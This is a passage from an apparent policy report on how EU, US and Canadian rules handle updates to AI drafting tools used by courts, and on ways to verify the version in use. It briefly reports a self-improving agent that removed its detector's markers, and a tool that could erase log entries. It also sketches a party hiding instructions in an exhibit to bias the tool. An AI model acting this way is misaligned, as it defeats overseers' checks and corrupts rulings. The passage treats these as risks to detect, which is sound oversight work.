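| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Expected harms and human oversight | A regulator, with a summary in the database |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Performance in use, and serious incidents | The vendor, and a regulator for incidents |
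| Notice of use (Article 26) | The fact that a high-risk system is in use | The people concerned |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An affected person who asks |

The technical documentation comes closest to a full change history. Annex IV requires it to identify the version, show how that version relates to earlier ones and describe the relevant changes the provider has made. If the tool writes a program for itself, the provider has not literally made that change, but the general duty to keep the documentation up to date should cover it. The provider must keep the documentation available to regulators for ten years, but this duty does not extend to litigants.

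The logs are better suited to detecting self-modification. Article 12 requires them to make it possible to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification, so a tool that could save new programs without logging them would be hard to justify. But the Act only requires the vendor and the court to keep logs for at least six months. If the logs are deleted after six months, the record of a draft written in June could be gone before a party appeals a December ruling.

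A litigant could learn something about changes to a court tool from the EU database, where entries for court tools are public and those for policing and migration are restricted. A provider's entry must include the instructions for use, which must describe pre-determined changes. A party in Vienna could therefore read that the vendor retrains the tool every three months, but she would not learn which retraining came before her hearing. A substantial modification might be easier to detect, since Recital 128 treats the modified system as a new one, and the provider would presumably have to register it or at least update its entry. Smaller changes might not require an update to the entry.

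The impact assessment could also reveal a change, but only indirectly. A court must carry out the assessment before first using a high-risk system, and must update it if the court considers that an element, such as the expected harms or human oversight arrangements, has changed. A court that does not know about a new model has no reason to update its assessment.

Only the last two rows of the table list duties to inform the people in a case directly. Under Article 26, a court that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about natural persons (people, not companies) must tell them so. In the age discrimination case, the employee would receive this notice but her employer, a company, would not. The notice is about the use of the system, so the court could notify her once and then change versions several times without telling her anything more.

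Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the court for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the system's output that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The preamble describes these as decisions "mainly based" on the output, so a judge who had used a draft only as a starting point could say that the right did not apply. If the right did apply, the employee could argue that an honest account of the system's role must identify the version that wrote the draft. The argument has some support in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure actually applied. Article 86 does not mention versions or changes, however, and the employee would have to ask for the explanation.

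A separate EU directive covers consumer disputes outside court. The European Commission notes that amendments made to it in 2025 also require that parties be told when automated decision-making is used, and let them request human review of the outcome.

The Act's rules on testing may come closest to requiring notice of a change. Software companies often compare versions by sending some users' requests to the new one and the rest to the old one. If a vendor did this with a court tool, two motions filed on the same morning could go through different versions. CERRE explains that such a test could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before release, but only with safeguards that include a registered plan and participants' informed consent. If participants include litigants as well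 as judges, the employee would learn about the new version because the vendor would need her consent. She would lose that protection under Article 60 once the vendor released the version to every court.

No provision of the Act requires anyone to tell a litigant that a system has changed. Vendors and courts may not reliably tell each other about changes either. According to CERRE, the Act largely leaves open how companies in the supply chain should notify one another of modifications. A third party that modifies a system does not appear to have a direct duty to tell the original provider, even if the change makes the third party the new provider.

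### Self-assessment and judicial independence

For most high-risk uses in Annex III, including those in courts, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and needs no outside approval. The vendor of the Vienna tool would therefore decide whether the tool was high-risk, which future changes to plan for, whether the September update fell within the plan, and whether the modified tool passed. It would also bear the resulting costs if it found that an update was substantial.

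Regulators can check some of this afterwards. A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) must document its reasons and register the system, though *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified what the registration must contain. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, can order the provider to comply if it disagrees with the classification, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A litigant who suspects a breach can complain to the same authority under Article 85, but the complaint does not reopen her case.

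Article 74 requires each country to assign market surveillance of court tools to its data protection authority or to a body that meets similar conditions of independence. It also forbids regulators to affect the independence of judges or interfere with their judicial work. The EU's data protection law similarly bars data protection authorities from supervising how courts process personal data when acting in their judicial capacity.

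An authority could probably inspect the vendor's change history without crossing that line, since the file concerns a product and contains no judge's reasoning. Asking a judge why she accepted the December draft would almost certainly cross it. The hardest cases fall between these two, such as when the authority finds that an unassessed model has drafted rulings for three months and orders the vendor to withdraw it. The order would not decide any motion, but a judge might lose a tool she relied on in the middle of a case, and the parties might ask her to reconsider earlier rulings. The courts would decide under national procedure whether to reopen those rulings.

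The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise some AI systems in place of national authorities. The 2026 regulation gives it sole authority over a system when companies in the same group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as where sector-specific supervision already exists. A vendor that uses models from unrelated companies, as Learned Hand does, would stay under national supervision, and so would the court.

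### The new timetable and older systems

The duties for court tools were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the start moved to 2 December 2027 for areas including the administration of justice. According to the regulation's preamble, the date moved because technical standards and national assessment systems were delayed, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

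Article 111 treats systems already in use differently. As adopted in 2024, it applies the high-risk rules to a system put into service before 2 August 2026 only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The rules were due to start on the same day, so the cut-off should presumably move with them to December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant design change.

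Suppose the Vienna court installs its tool in March 2027. If nothing significant changes, it has until August 2030 to comply. If the vendor replaces the model in February 2028 and the replacement counts as significant, the rules apply from then. A private arbitration body that installed the same tool on the same day would have no 2030 deadline, because it is not a public authority. It could keep using the tool outside the high-risk rules as long as the design did not change significantly, which would give the vendor a reason to describe each update as minor.

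Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and an older system may never have had that assessment. In that case, the vendor could not excuse an update by pointing to an approved plan, and a regulator would have no assessed baseline to compare it with. They would have to argue about whether the update affected the system's compliance or changed its purpose, using whatever records the vendor had kept.

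### What the Commission's guidelines have yet to settle

The Commission plans to publish separate guidance on substantial modification. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists it among the planned guidelines, along with guidance on responsibilities in the supply chain and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale. In June 2026, CERRE said the AI Office was still developing the guidance, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft since. The classification guidelines of May 2026 help determine whether a tool is high-risk, but not whether an update to it is a substantial modification.

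CERRE proposes three signs that a change has affected compliance: the system has new functions that create or increase risks, it performs significantly differently at its main task, or it has changed significantly in other respects, such as bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret it. CERRE would add numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that usually do and do not qualify, as EU guidance on medical device software already provides.

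These criteria would settle some of the doubtful cases for the Vienna tool. A self-written program for predicting appeals is a new function with new risks. A model replacement that raised accuracy from 80% to 86% would probably count as a significant difference in performance, so it could be a substantial modification even though it improved the tool. The update that gained 70 cases and lost 70 could still fall below a threshold that measured only average accuracy, but it would exceed a limit on outcome churn set above the noise floor.

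Small updates raise a further problem because they add up. Suppose each quarterly version of the tool decides 3% of motions differently from the version before, and the vendor treats anything under 5% as routine. Assume that each motion can only be granted or denied, and that every update reverses motions at random. Some later updates will then reverse a motion back to its original result. With *p* as the share reversed by each update and *n* as the number of updates, the share that differs from the original version is:

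(1 − (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ) / 2

After eight updates, or two years, this gives (1 − 0.94⁸) / 2, or about 19.5%. The tool would decide nearly one motion in five differently from the version the vendor originally assessed, although no single update had come near the threshold. CERRE suggests a periodic review of whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification. For a court tool, the review would need to compare the current version with the assessed one, so the vendor would have to keep the original version or at least its answers to a fixed set of test motions.

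CERRE also warns against defining substantial modification so broadly that providers stop improving their systems for fear of another assessment. It would generally exclude routine updates. A narrow definition would suit companies that update their products often, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone. The gaps CERRE finds in the Act don't depend on whether companies prefer a narrow definition, and the delay to the high-risk rules gives the Commission time to address them. CERRE asks for clearer duties to notify others of modifications, but only among model companies, system providers and deployers. If the Commission accepted that recommendation in full, the Vienna court would learn about the September update, but the employee still might not.

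## Rules on later changes in other laws

From 1 January 2027, a rejected job applicant in Colorado will be able to ask which version of an automated system contributed to the rejection, a right the employee in Vienna lacks. Colorado's law does not list court rulings among the decisions it covers, and most other laws on changing software also leave judges out. These laws still show how a duty for courts might work. A regulator can approve changes in advance, the body using a system can reassess it afterwards, or the developer can report what it changed.

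### Approval in advance for medical devices

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For software retrained every few months, that could mean a new application each time. A December 2022 statute lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

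Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) would have it write a plan in three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining the model on photographs from new types of camera, and specifies how the changed software should perform.
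- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release the software, with pass marks fixed in advance. The test photographs should be separate from the training data and should generally come from different clinics.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition, keeps these three parts.

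Before the company releases a retrained version, it must check that the plan describes the change and that itSfollowed the plan's methods and met its performance criteria, according to the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). If both are true, the company documents the change and releases the new version. If the software misses a criterion by one point, the company cannot release it under the plan, even though the retraining was planned. The ordinary rules then apply, and they will usually require a new submission, because a plan contains only changes that would otherwise have needed one.

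Plans are optional, and the FDA decides for each device which changes a plan may cover. Changes to a device's inputs or to its compatibility with other equipment may be suitable, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025). A plan applies to the version of the device that the FDA authorised, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan has to establish the plan again for the modified device.

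The FDA's guidance covers software that people retrain and software that changes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The manufacturer still has to specify the changes and the tests, so open-ended self-modification would fit the guidance as badly as it would fit the EU AI Act.

One rule deals with the accumulation of small changes. Many medical devices reach the US market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA requires a comparison with the version it reviewed, not with a version the manufacturer has since changed under the plan. Without this rule, each new device could differ a little from a product that had already changed since the agency reviewed it.

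An early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides medical staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its 2021 action plan on AI devices highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change plan for future modifications. In one of the supporting studies, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise took images with the software's help, and five cardiologists judged whether the images were good enough for diagnosis.

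That study is a better precedent for courts than a breath-testing device because the researchers had no instrument reading to compare the images with and relied on expert judgement. Experienced judges could rate draft rulings similarly, but they would probably disagree more often than the cardiologists did, since a usable image of a heart valve is easier to recognise than the right result on a close motion.

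### A change plan for a court tool

No American agency reviews court software the way the FDA reviews medical devices. A court could still ask for a similar plan when it buys a tool, and a body such as the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, could review the plan. This would also avoid having an executive agency approve the software judges use.

The description of modifications for a drafting tool might allow the vendor to add new appellate decisions every night and to replace the underlying model with a new dated snapshot twice a year. It would exclude routing motions to another company's model or letting the tool save notes about legal content. The vendor would have trouble promising any of this if it requested models by alias, because its supplier could then make a change that the plan excluded.

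The modification protocol would need test motions that the vendor had never seen, drawn from several courts. It could set a minimum accuracy for each area of law and a maximum for outcome churn, measured against both the version the court first approved and the most recent one. In the earlier example where each quarterly update reversed 3% of motions, every update would pass a 5% limit if the vendor compared it only with its predecessor. The second update would fail if compared with the approved version, because it would reverse about 5.8% of motions.

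A court would also need release rules that a clinic might not need. The vendor could give 30 days' notice of an update, and the court could keep using the old version for motions already filed, so that the same version processed both sides' papers. The old version would have to stay available until the time for appeal had passed. Under these rules, the September update in the summary judgment example would not have affected the December draft, because the parties had filed their papers by June.

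The comparison with medicine is weakest for the impact assessment. A device maker can weigh fewer missed cancers against more false alarms, and both concern patients' health. If an update to a court's AI system makes employers' defences easier to prove and employees' claims harder to prove, it shifts losses from employers to employees. A vendor has no authority to decide that such a shift is acceptable, so the reviewing body would have to see results for each type of party.

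Under the FDA's system, the people who operate a device learn more about changes to it than the people it affects. The Digital Medicine Society, a professional body, notes in its summary of the guidance that manufacturers should specify how they will communicate changes to users. The 2022 statute also lets the FDA require notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan. A clinic might therefore learn about a new version when its patients do not. If a court copied this system unchanged, the judge might likewise learn about a new version when the litigants do not.

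### Reassessment in Canada and US federal agencies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making puts the duty on the government body that uses a system. A federal department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it uses software to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a benefit. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements for review and human involvement at higher levels. The department must publish the results, and it must review and update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes.

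That trigger would apply if a benefits tool began to detect fraud, but might not if a new model did the same job differently. The scheduled review should eventually cover the new model, but the questionnaire is about things such as the type of decision, the data and the safeguards, so two versions could receive the same score while deciding many cases differently.

Another of the directive's rules would be more useful to a litigant. As issued in 2019, the directive required departments that license proprietary software to obtain and keep every released version, and to retain the right to test those versions for purposes including judicial proceedings. Someone challenging a decision could then ask for a test of the version that helped make it. The rule suits software that a department installs on its own computers, but a vendor that rents its model from another company cannot hand over a copy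 of the weights.

The directive concerns administrative decisions by officials of federal institutions, so it does not cover rulings by judges. It may cover some federal tribunals, such as the Immigration and Refugee Board, which decides refugee claims. The Board is part of the executive, and its members find facts and apply law much as judges do.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, has a similar boundary. It applies to executive agencies, not the federal courts, but immigration judges and the administrative law judges who hear social security appeals work for such agencies. The memorandum requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it, but an agency could argue that an AI draft that an immigration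 judge had rewritten was not a principal basis for the decision.

The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment, carry out an impact assessment and monitor the systems in use. The monitoring must be able to detect changes after deployment whether or not the vendor announces them, so it could in principle catch an unannounced update or an instruction the system wrote for itself. However, the memorandum does not require the agency to tell the person in the case what it found, and it lets the agency's chief AI officer waive the minimum practices for a particular use.

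### Colorado's change from assessment to notice

Colorado's 2024 AI statute would also have required organisations using high-risk systems to repeat their impact assessments every year and within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". It had an exception for continued learning, similar to the one in the EU AI Act, but the statute never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, after he and the federal government criticised the older law's breadth. The replacement drops the annual assessments but retains disclosure and record-keeping duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

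The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It keeps the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but narrows it to a deliberate change that materially alters what the system is for, judging by the developer's intentions, documents and advertising, the system's configuration, or the contract. Replacing a hiring tool's model would not meet this definition if employers kept using the tool in the same way.

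A second term, "material update", covers that replacement. It means a new version, patch or other revision that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use. The definition expressly includes changes to model parameters and default settings. It excludes bug fixes and routine maintenance unless they have that effect.

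Developers must tell the organisations that use their systems about both kinds of change within a reasonable time. They may use public release notes for this if they also tell each customer directly that the notes are available. Of the nine model companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored, eight kept public release notes or changelogs, but only two used them to flag changes relevant to safety.

The law entitles the affected person to part of this information. Within 30 days of an adverse decision that the system materially influenced, the organisation must explain the system's role and how to request more details, including the version number if there is one. The person can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. An organisation that withholds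 a trade secret must tell the person that it has withheld something.

A version number would help the party who lost the December motion only if she had another to compare it with. Colorado's law does not entitle anyone to be told that the version changed while a decision was pending, or how it changed. Developers must keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years, but the law does not give the affected person a right to read them. She also cannot sue under the law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. ArentFox Schiff puts the penalties at up to $20,000 per violation, and in many cases the company first gets 60 days to correct the problem.

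The definitions do not clearly cover self-modification. If a hiring tool saved a note that a manager preferred applicants from large firms, nobody would have deliberately changed the tool. The note might not count as an update or revision of the product, and the developer might not know about it. A regulator could reply that a company that builds a tool to rewrite its own instructions should know that the tool's outputs will change. The new law has no express exception for continued learning.

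The law covers areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and public benefits, but not court rulings. It also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or draft material for human review of administrative processing. Whether it covers private arbitration is less clear. If the American Arbitration Association extended its AI Arbitrator to disputes over pay, an employee in Colorado could argue that the award was a decision about her compensation, and that a system which makes a "preliminary decision" does more than draft material. The law's wording leaves room for that argument, but nobody can have tested it yet.

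### Public reports by model developers

Companies that train the largest models have separate duties, which can apply to the suppliers behind a court's tool. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

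California's SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so each developer initially has to decide what it means. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A report under either law could alert Learned Hand to a new model from one of its suppliers, but it probably would not reveal a change in how that model handles age discrimination claims. Both laws focus on catastrophic harm, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model could become much worse at reading depositions without any change in its risk of causing such harm.

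The EU's duties for general-purpose models are more useful to a vendor. The model's developer must give technical documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, and keep it up to date. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, developers keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after releasing the model. A vendor responding to an appeal could therefore ask for the documentation of a model its supplier had retired. It would get only the documentation, so it could not use the old model to generate the draft again.

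For the most capable models, signatories also give the AI Office a report on risks and how they control them. They must update it when there is reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for instance if further training, new tools or more computing power during use has materially changed what the model can do. This covers capability gains that don't change the model's weights. But a litigant would learn little from the report, because it goes to the regulator and concerns large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks.

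### What a compute threshold misses

Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 set a different test for companies that modify another company's general-purpose model. The modifying company becomes a model provider itself if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If it cannot find out how much computing power the original used, it uses fixed figures from the guidelines instead.

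A court vendor is very unlikely to reach one third. Training compute is roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (its individual weights) and each token, or fragment of text, that it trains on:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴. A vendor then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of appellate decisions, perhaps a thousand long opinions:

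6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is 1/500,000 of the threshold, even though training on a thousand opinions could well change how the model decides close cases. To reach the threshold, the vendor would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, far more text than any country's courts have published.

Other changes use no training compute, such as rewriting the tool's instructions, adding a program for calculating deadlines or letting the tool save notes about each judge. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved at programming without any training of its model. Abraham and Bucknall point out more generally that the threshold mainly addresses fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to a deployed system.

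The Commission designed the threshold to decide who takes on a model developer's duties, not to tell users about updates, and it spares thousands of small companies from those duties. The Commission expected few modifications to meet it at first. The AI Act's separate rules on high-risk systems would deal with a fine-tuned court tool. The threshold becomes a problem only if someone uses it as a disclosure test for courts, because a rule based on compute would miss nearly every change that a vendor, a court or the tool itself is likely to make.

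### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software and connected devices, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. Its definition of a substantial modification closely resembles the AI Act's. A change counts as substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the essential security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it.

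The European Commission has explained this definition in more detail than the one in the AI Act. According to CERRE, draft guidance applies it to software updates based on whether they bring risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. The factors include whether an update opens a new route for attackers, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk.

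Suppose an update lets a drafting tool open files that the parties attach to their motions. A dishonest party could then hide instructions in an exhibit telling the tool to favour its side. Because this creates a new way to attack the system, the update would probably be substantial unless the manufacturer had already assessed the risk. An update that reversed 140 out of 1,000 rulings without affecting security would not be substantial.

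An update can also improve security but worsen outcomes. The manufacturer might respond to the attack with a filter that removes anything resembling an instruction from the exhibits. The Act generally treats a security update as routine if it reduces risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged. But the filter might also delete an instruction that matters to the case, such as a manager's email telling staff to "ignore applications from anyone over 50". CERRE accordingly sees the draft guidance as useful to the AI Act mainly for its method of separating routine from substantial updates, not for the threshold it sets.

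The Act has no general exclusion for products that courts buy. However, it does not normally cover software that customers only use online, unless the online service is part of a product that the manufacturer supplies. A drafting tool that judges open in a web browser may therefore be outside the Act. Where the Act applies, the manufacturer must send users advisory messages with its security updates. The court's IT department would receive these messages, but the Act does not require the department to pass them on to the parties.

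### The rules compared

Under most of these laws, the company that changes the software is the first to decide whether the change counts. Canada's directive and the US memorandum leave that decision to the public body using the system, which may not know that the software has changed.

| Law | Trigger | Who decides first | Who is told | Is continued learning exempt? | Are courts covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
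| FDA change plan | Significant change outside the authorised plan | Manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has approved | FDA, and users of the device | Only from a new submission, and only within the plan | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Usually the provider | Regulators, with some details in a public database | Yes, if pre-determined | Yes, from December 2027 |
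| Canada's directive | Change in functionality or scope, or a scheduled review | Federal department | Public, through the published assessment | No | No, but possibly some tribunals |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Change found through monitoring | Federal agency | Mainly the agency itself | No | No, but some adjudicators in executive agencies |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Material update, or material change of use | Developer | Organisation using the system; affected people can request the version number | No express exemption | No; private arbitration is arguable |
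| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | New or substantially modified frontier model | Developer | Public | No express exemption | No, only model suppliers |
| EU rules for modified general-purpose models | Modification using over one third of the original training compute | Company that modifies the model | AI Office on request, and companies building on the model | No, further training counts | No, only model suppliers and modifiers |
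| EU code of practice, most capable models | Material change that undermines the risk report | Developer | AI Office | No | No, only model suppliers |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Change that affects security compliance or alters the purpose | Manufacturer | Users, about security updates | No express exemption | Yes, as buyers of covered products |

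## Checking that the system in use is the one that was assessed

A rejected applicant in Colorado who asks for a version number will have to trust the company's answer, because software can change while its version number stays the same. A court has the same problem when it needs to know in December whether a drafting tool is still the one it assessed in June.

A court can check whether an AI tool has changed without seeing the model's weights or architecture, and this is simpler than judging whether the change was an improvement. It can either ask the vendor and its suppliers for cryptographic evidence or compare the tool's answers over time. The comparison requires only black-box access (the ability to send inputs and read outputs), but it can never give complete certainty.

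### A fingerprint for each part

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single number in a model's weights gives a different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the weights from the hash, so a company can publish the hash without revealing its model. If the hash recorded in June matches the one computed in December, the weights are the same.

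The rest of an AI system can change while its model's weights stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, changed only its code, so a hash of the weights would have stayed the same through every improvement. A record for a court tool therefore needs an entry for each part that can change.

| Part of the tool | What to record | Who can record it, for a tool like Learned Hand |
|---|---|---|
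| Model weights | Hash of the weights | The model company |
| Instructions | Hash and full text | The vendor |
| Document collection | Hash of each dated edition | The vendor or the collection's publisher |
| Saved memory | Hash after each new or deleted note | Whoever hosts the tool |
| Tools and filters | Hash of the code and settings | The vendor, and the model company for its own filters |
| Routing | Which model handled each request | The vendor |
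| Human review | Dated policy on checking drafts | The court |

A vendor that rents its models must ask its suppliers to hash the weights. A hash also doesn't show how large a change was. Correcting a comma in the instructions changes the hash as completely as telling the tool to favour employers, so the record should include the text of the instructions as well.

### A log that the tool cannot edit

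Each time a part changes, the vendor can add an entry to a log with the date, the old and new hashes and the reason. It signs the entry with a private cryptographic key, which lets anyone with the matching public key confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Each entry also includes the hash of the one before:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

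If someone deletes the September entry, the October entry no longer matches what comes before it. Whoever controls both the log and the key could still rebuild every later entry. The court clerk or an independent body should therefore receive a copy of each hash as the vendor creates it, because a rebuilt log would not match those copies.

A tool's own notice that it has changed is weaker evidence, because a tool that can edit its log could delete an entry that lowered its test score. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent did something similar when it removed the markers its detector used.

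Asking the tool which version it is works even less well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models about themselves. The models could often name their family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or numerical precision reliably less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction that identified a model as Meta's Llama usually made it give the wrong name.

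Even a log kept outside the tool can be incomplete. If the vendor never records the September update, the log's hashes and signatures will still be valid. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes a similar objection to signed receipts, which come from the party whose conduct is in doubt. To establish what is running, the court therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the vendor's honesty.

### Attestation by the hardware

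Some processors can provide that evidence. They run software inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter from outside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a process called attestation, in which the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and the signature can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.

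The measurement initially covers the program that runs the model, not the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to extend it to secret weights:

1. The company runs its model with open-source server software, so anyone can read what that software does.
2. The hardware measures the server software and signs the result.
3. The server software hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to the signed evidence.
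4. The court compares that hash with the one from the assessment.

An auditor can also run a benchmark inside a protected area and attach the scores to the same hash. The court would then know that the model in use is the one that received those scores, without the company showing anyone the weights.

This protection slows the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced the text produced per second by just under 3% and delayed the first word by 11 milliseconds. With a single request, the reduction was about 15%. These figures date from 2025 and come from a small model, but even a 15% slowdown would hardly matter to a judge waiting for a draft.

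Self-modification is harder to deal with. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and uses that hash for every later answer, which is efficient if the weights never change. But if a tool retrained itself at noon, as a system like SEAL could, a hash taken at nine o'clock would no longer match its weights. The server software would have to hash the weights again after each training step. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing hashes on the graphics processor itself, which could make repeated hashing less of a burden. Notes that the tool saves in a database outside the protected area would need their own hashes.

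Attestation also means trusting the chip manufacturer instead of the vendor, and a flaw in the chip could make the attestation unreliable. Song points out that attestation ties the company to particular processors and does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. This could be a problem for Learned Hand, since Google is one of its suppliers. Courts also cannot obtain attestation from a supplier that does not offer it.

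### Proofs about a single answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a draft, without relying on the chip. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After the model produces a draft, the company computes a proof that the draft follows from the committed weights and the given input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) states that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds.

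Producing the proof is the expensive part. Xia and colleagues report that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. A 900-page deposition might contain 300,000 tokens, so at that rate the proof would take more than 32 hours:

300,000 × 0.39 = 117,000 seconds

The real figure would probably be higher, because some of the model's calculations grow faster than the length of the text. It would also be higher for a larger model, and the models courts rent are probably much larger.

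Proving times are falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports a time per parameter and token 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, which would cut the proving time for the deposition to between 30 and 50 minutes. But part of the gain comes from a faster processor, and Sable does not yet hide the weights, so a company with a secret model could not use it. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but it comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

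A faster approach gives a weaker guarantee. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to the model's calculations and 12 milliseconds to check the proof, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. The faster method depends on the assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces in their calculations, which is less certain than the mathematics behind zkLLM.

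Most of these proofs concern only the model. Song's design also commits the company to its hidden instructions, its numerical precision and the rule for choosing each word, so it would catch an undisclosed edit to the instructions. It does not check whether outside tools return true results, and it does not cover filters that run as separate models. At its default setting, a company could skip just under half of the committed computation and still pass. A court should not rely on the design yet, because Song works independently and has published it as a preprint, and the main test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

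For now, attestation is more practical for everyday use. A court could reserve proofs for a random sample of short drafts, or for one draft that a party disputes, provided the company had published its commitment before the dispute began. Both methods show only which software produced a draft, not whether the draft is legally sound.

### Comparing answers from June and December

If the suppliers offer no cryptographic evidence, the court can send the tool a fixed set of prompts in June, save the answers, and compare them with its answers to the same prompts in December. Differences in wording alone wouldn't show that the model had changed. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with each model set to choose the most likely word every time. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the copies, probably because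 of differences in hardware and software.

The court should therefore ask whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, which statisticians call a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for language models. It collects several answers to each prompt from both versions, then counts how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same token. In simplified form, the distance between the versions is:

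distance = average match within June + average match within December − 2 × average match between June and December

Suppose two June answers to the same prompt match in 20 positions on average, and so do two December answers, but a June answer and a December answer match in only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If the system had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

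To find out whether a distance of 12 is too large to be chance, the court can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 10 of the splits give a distance of 12 or more, chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time, and the court can conclude that the tool has changed.

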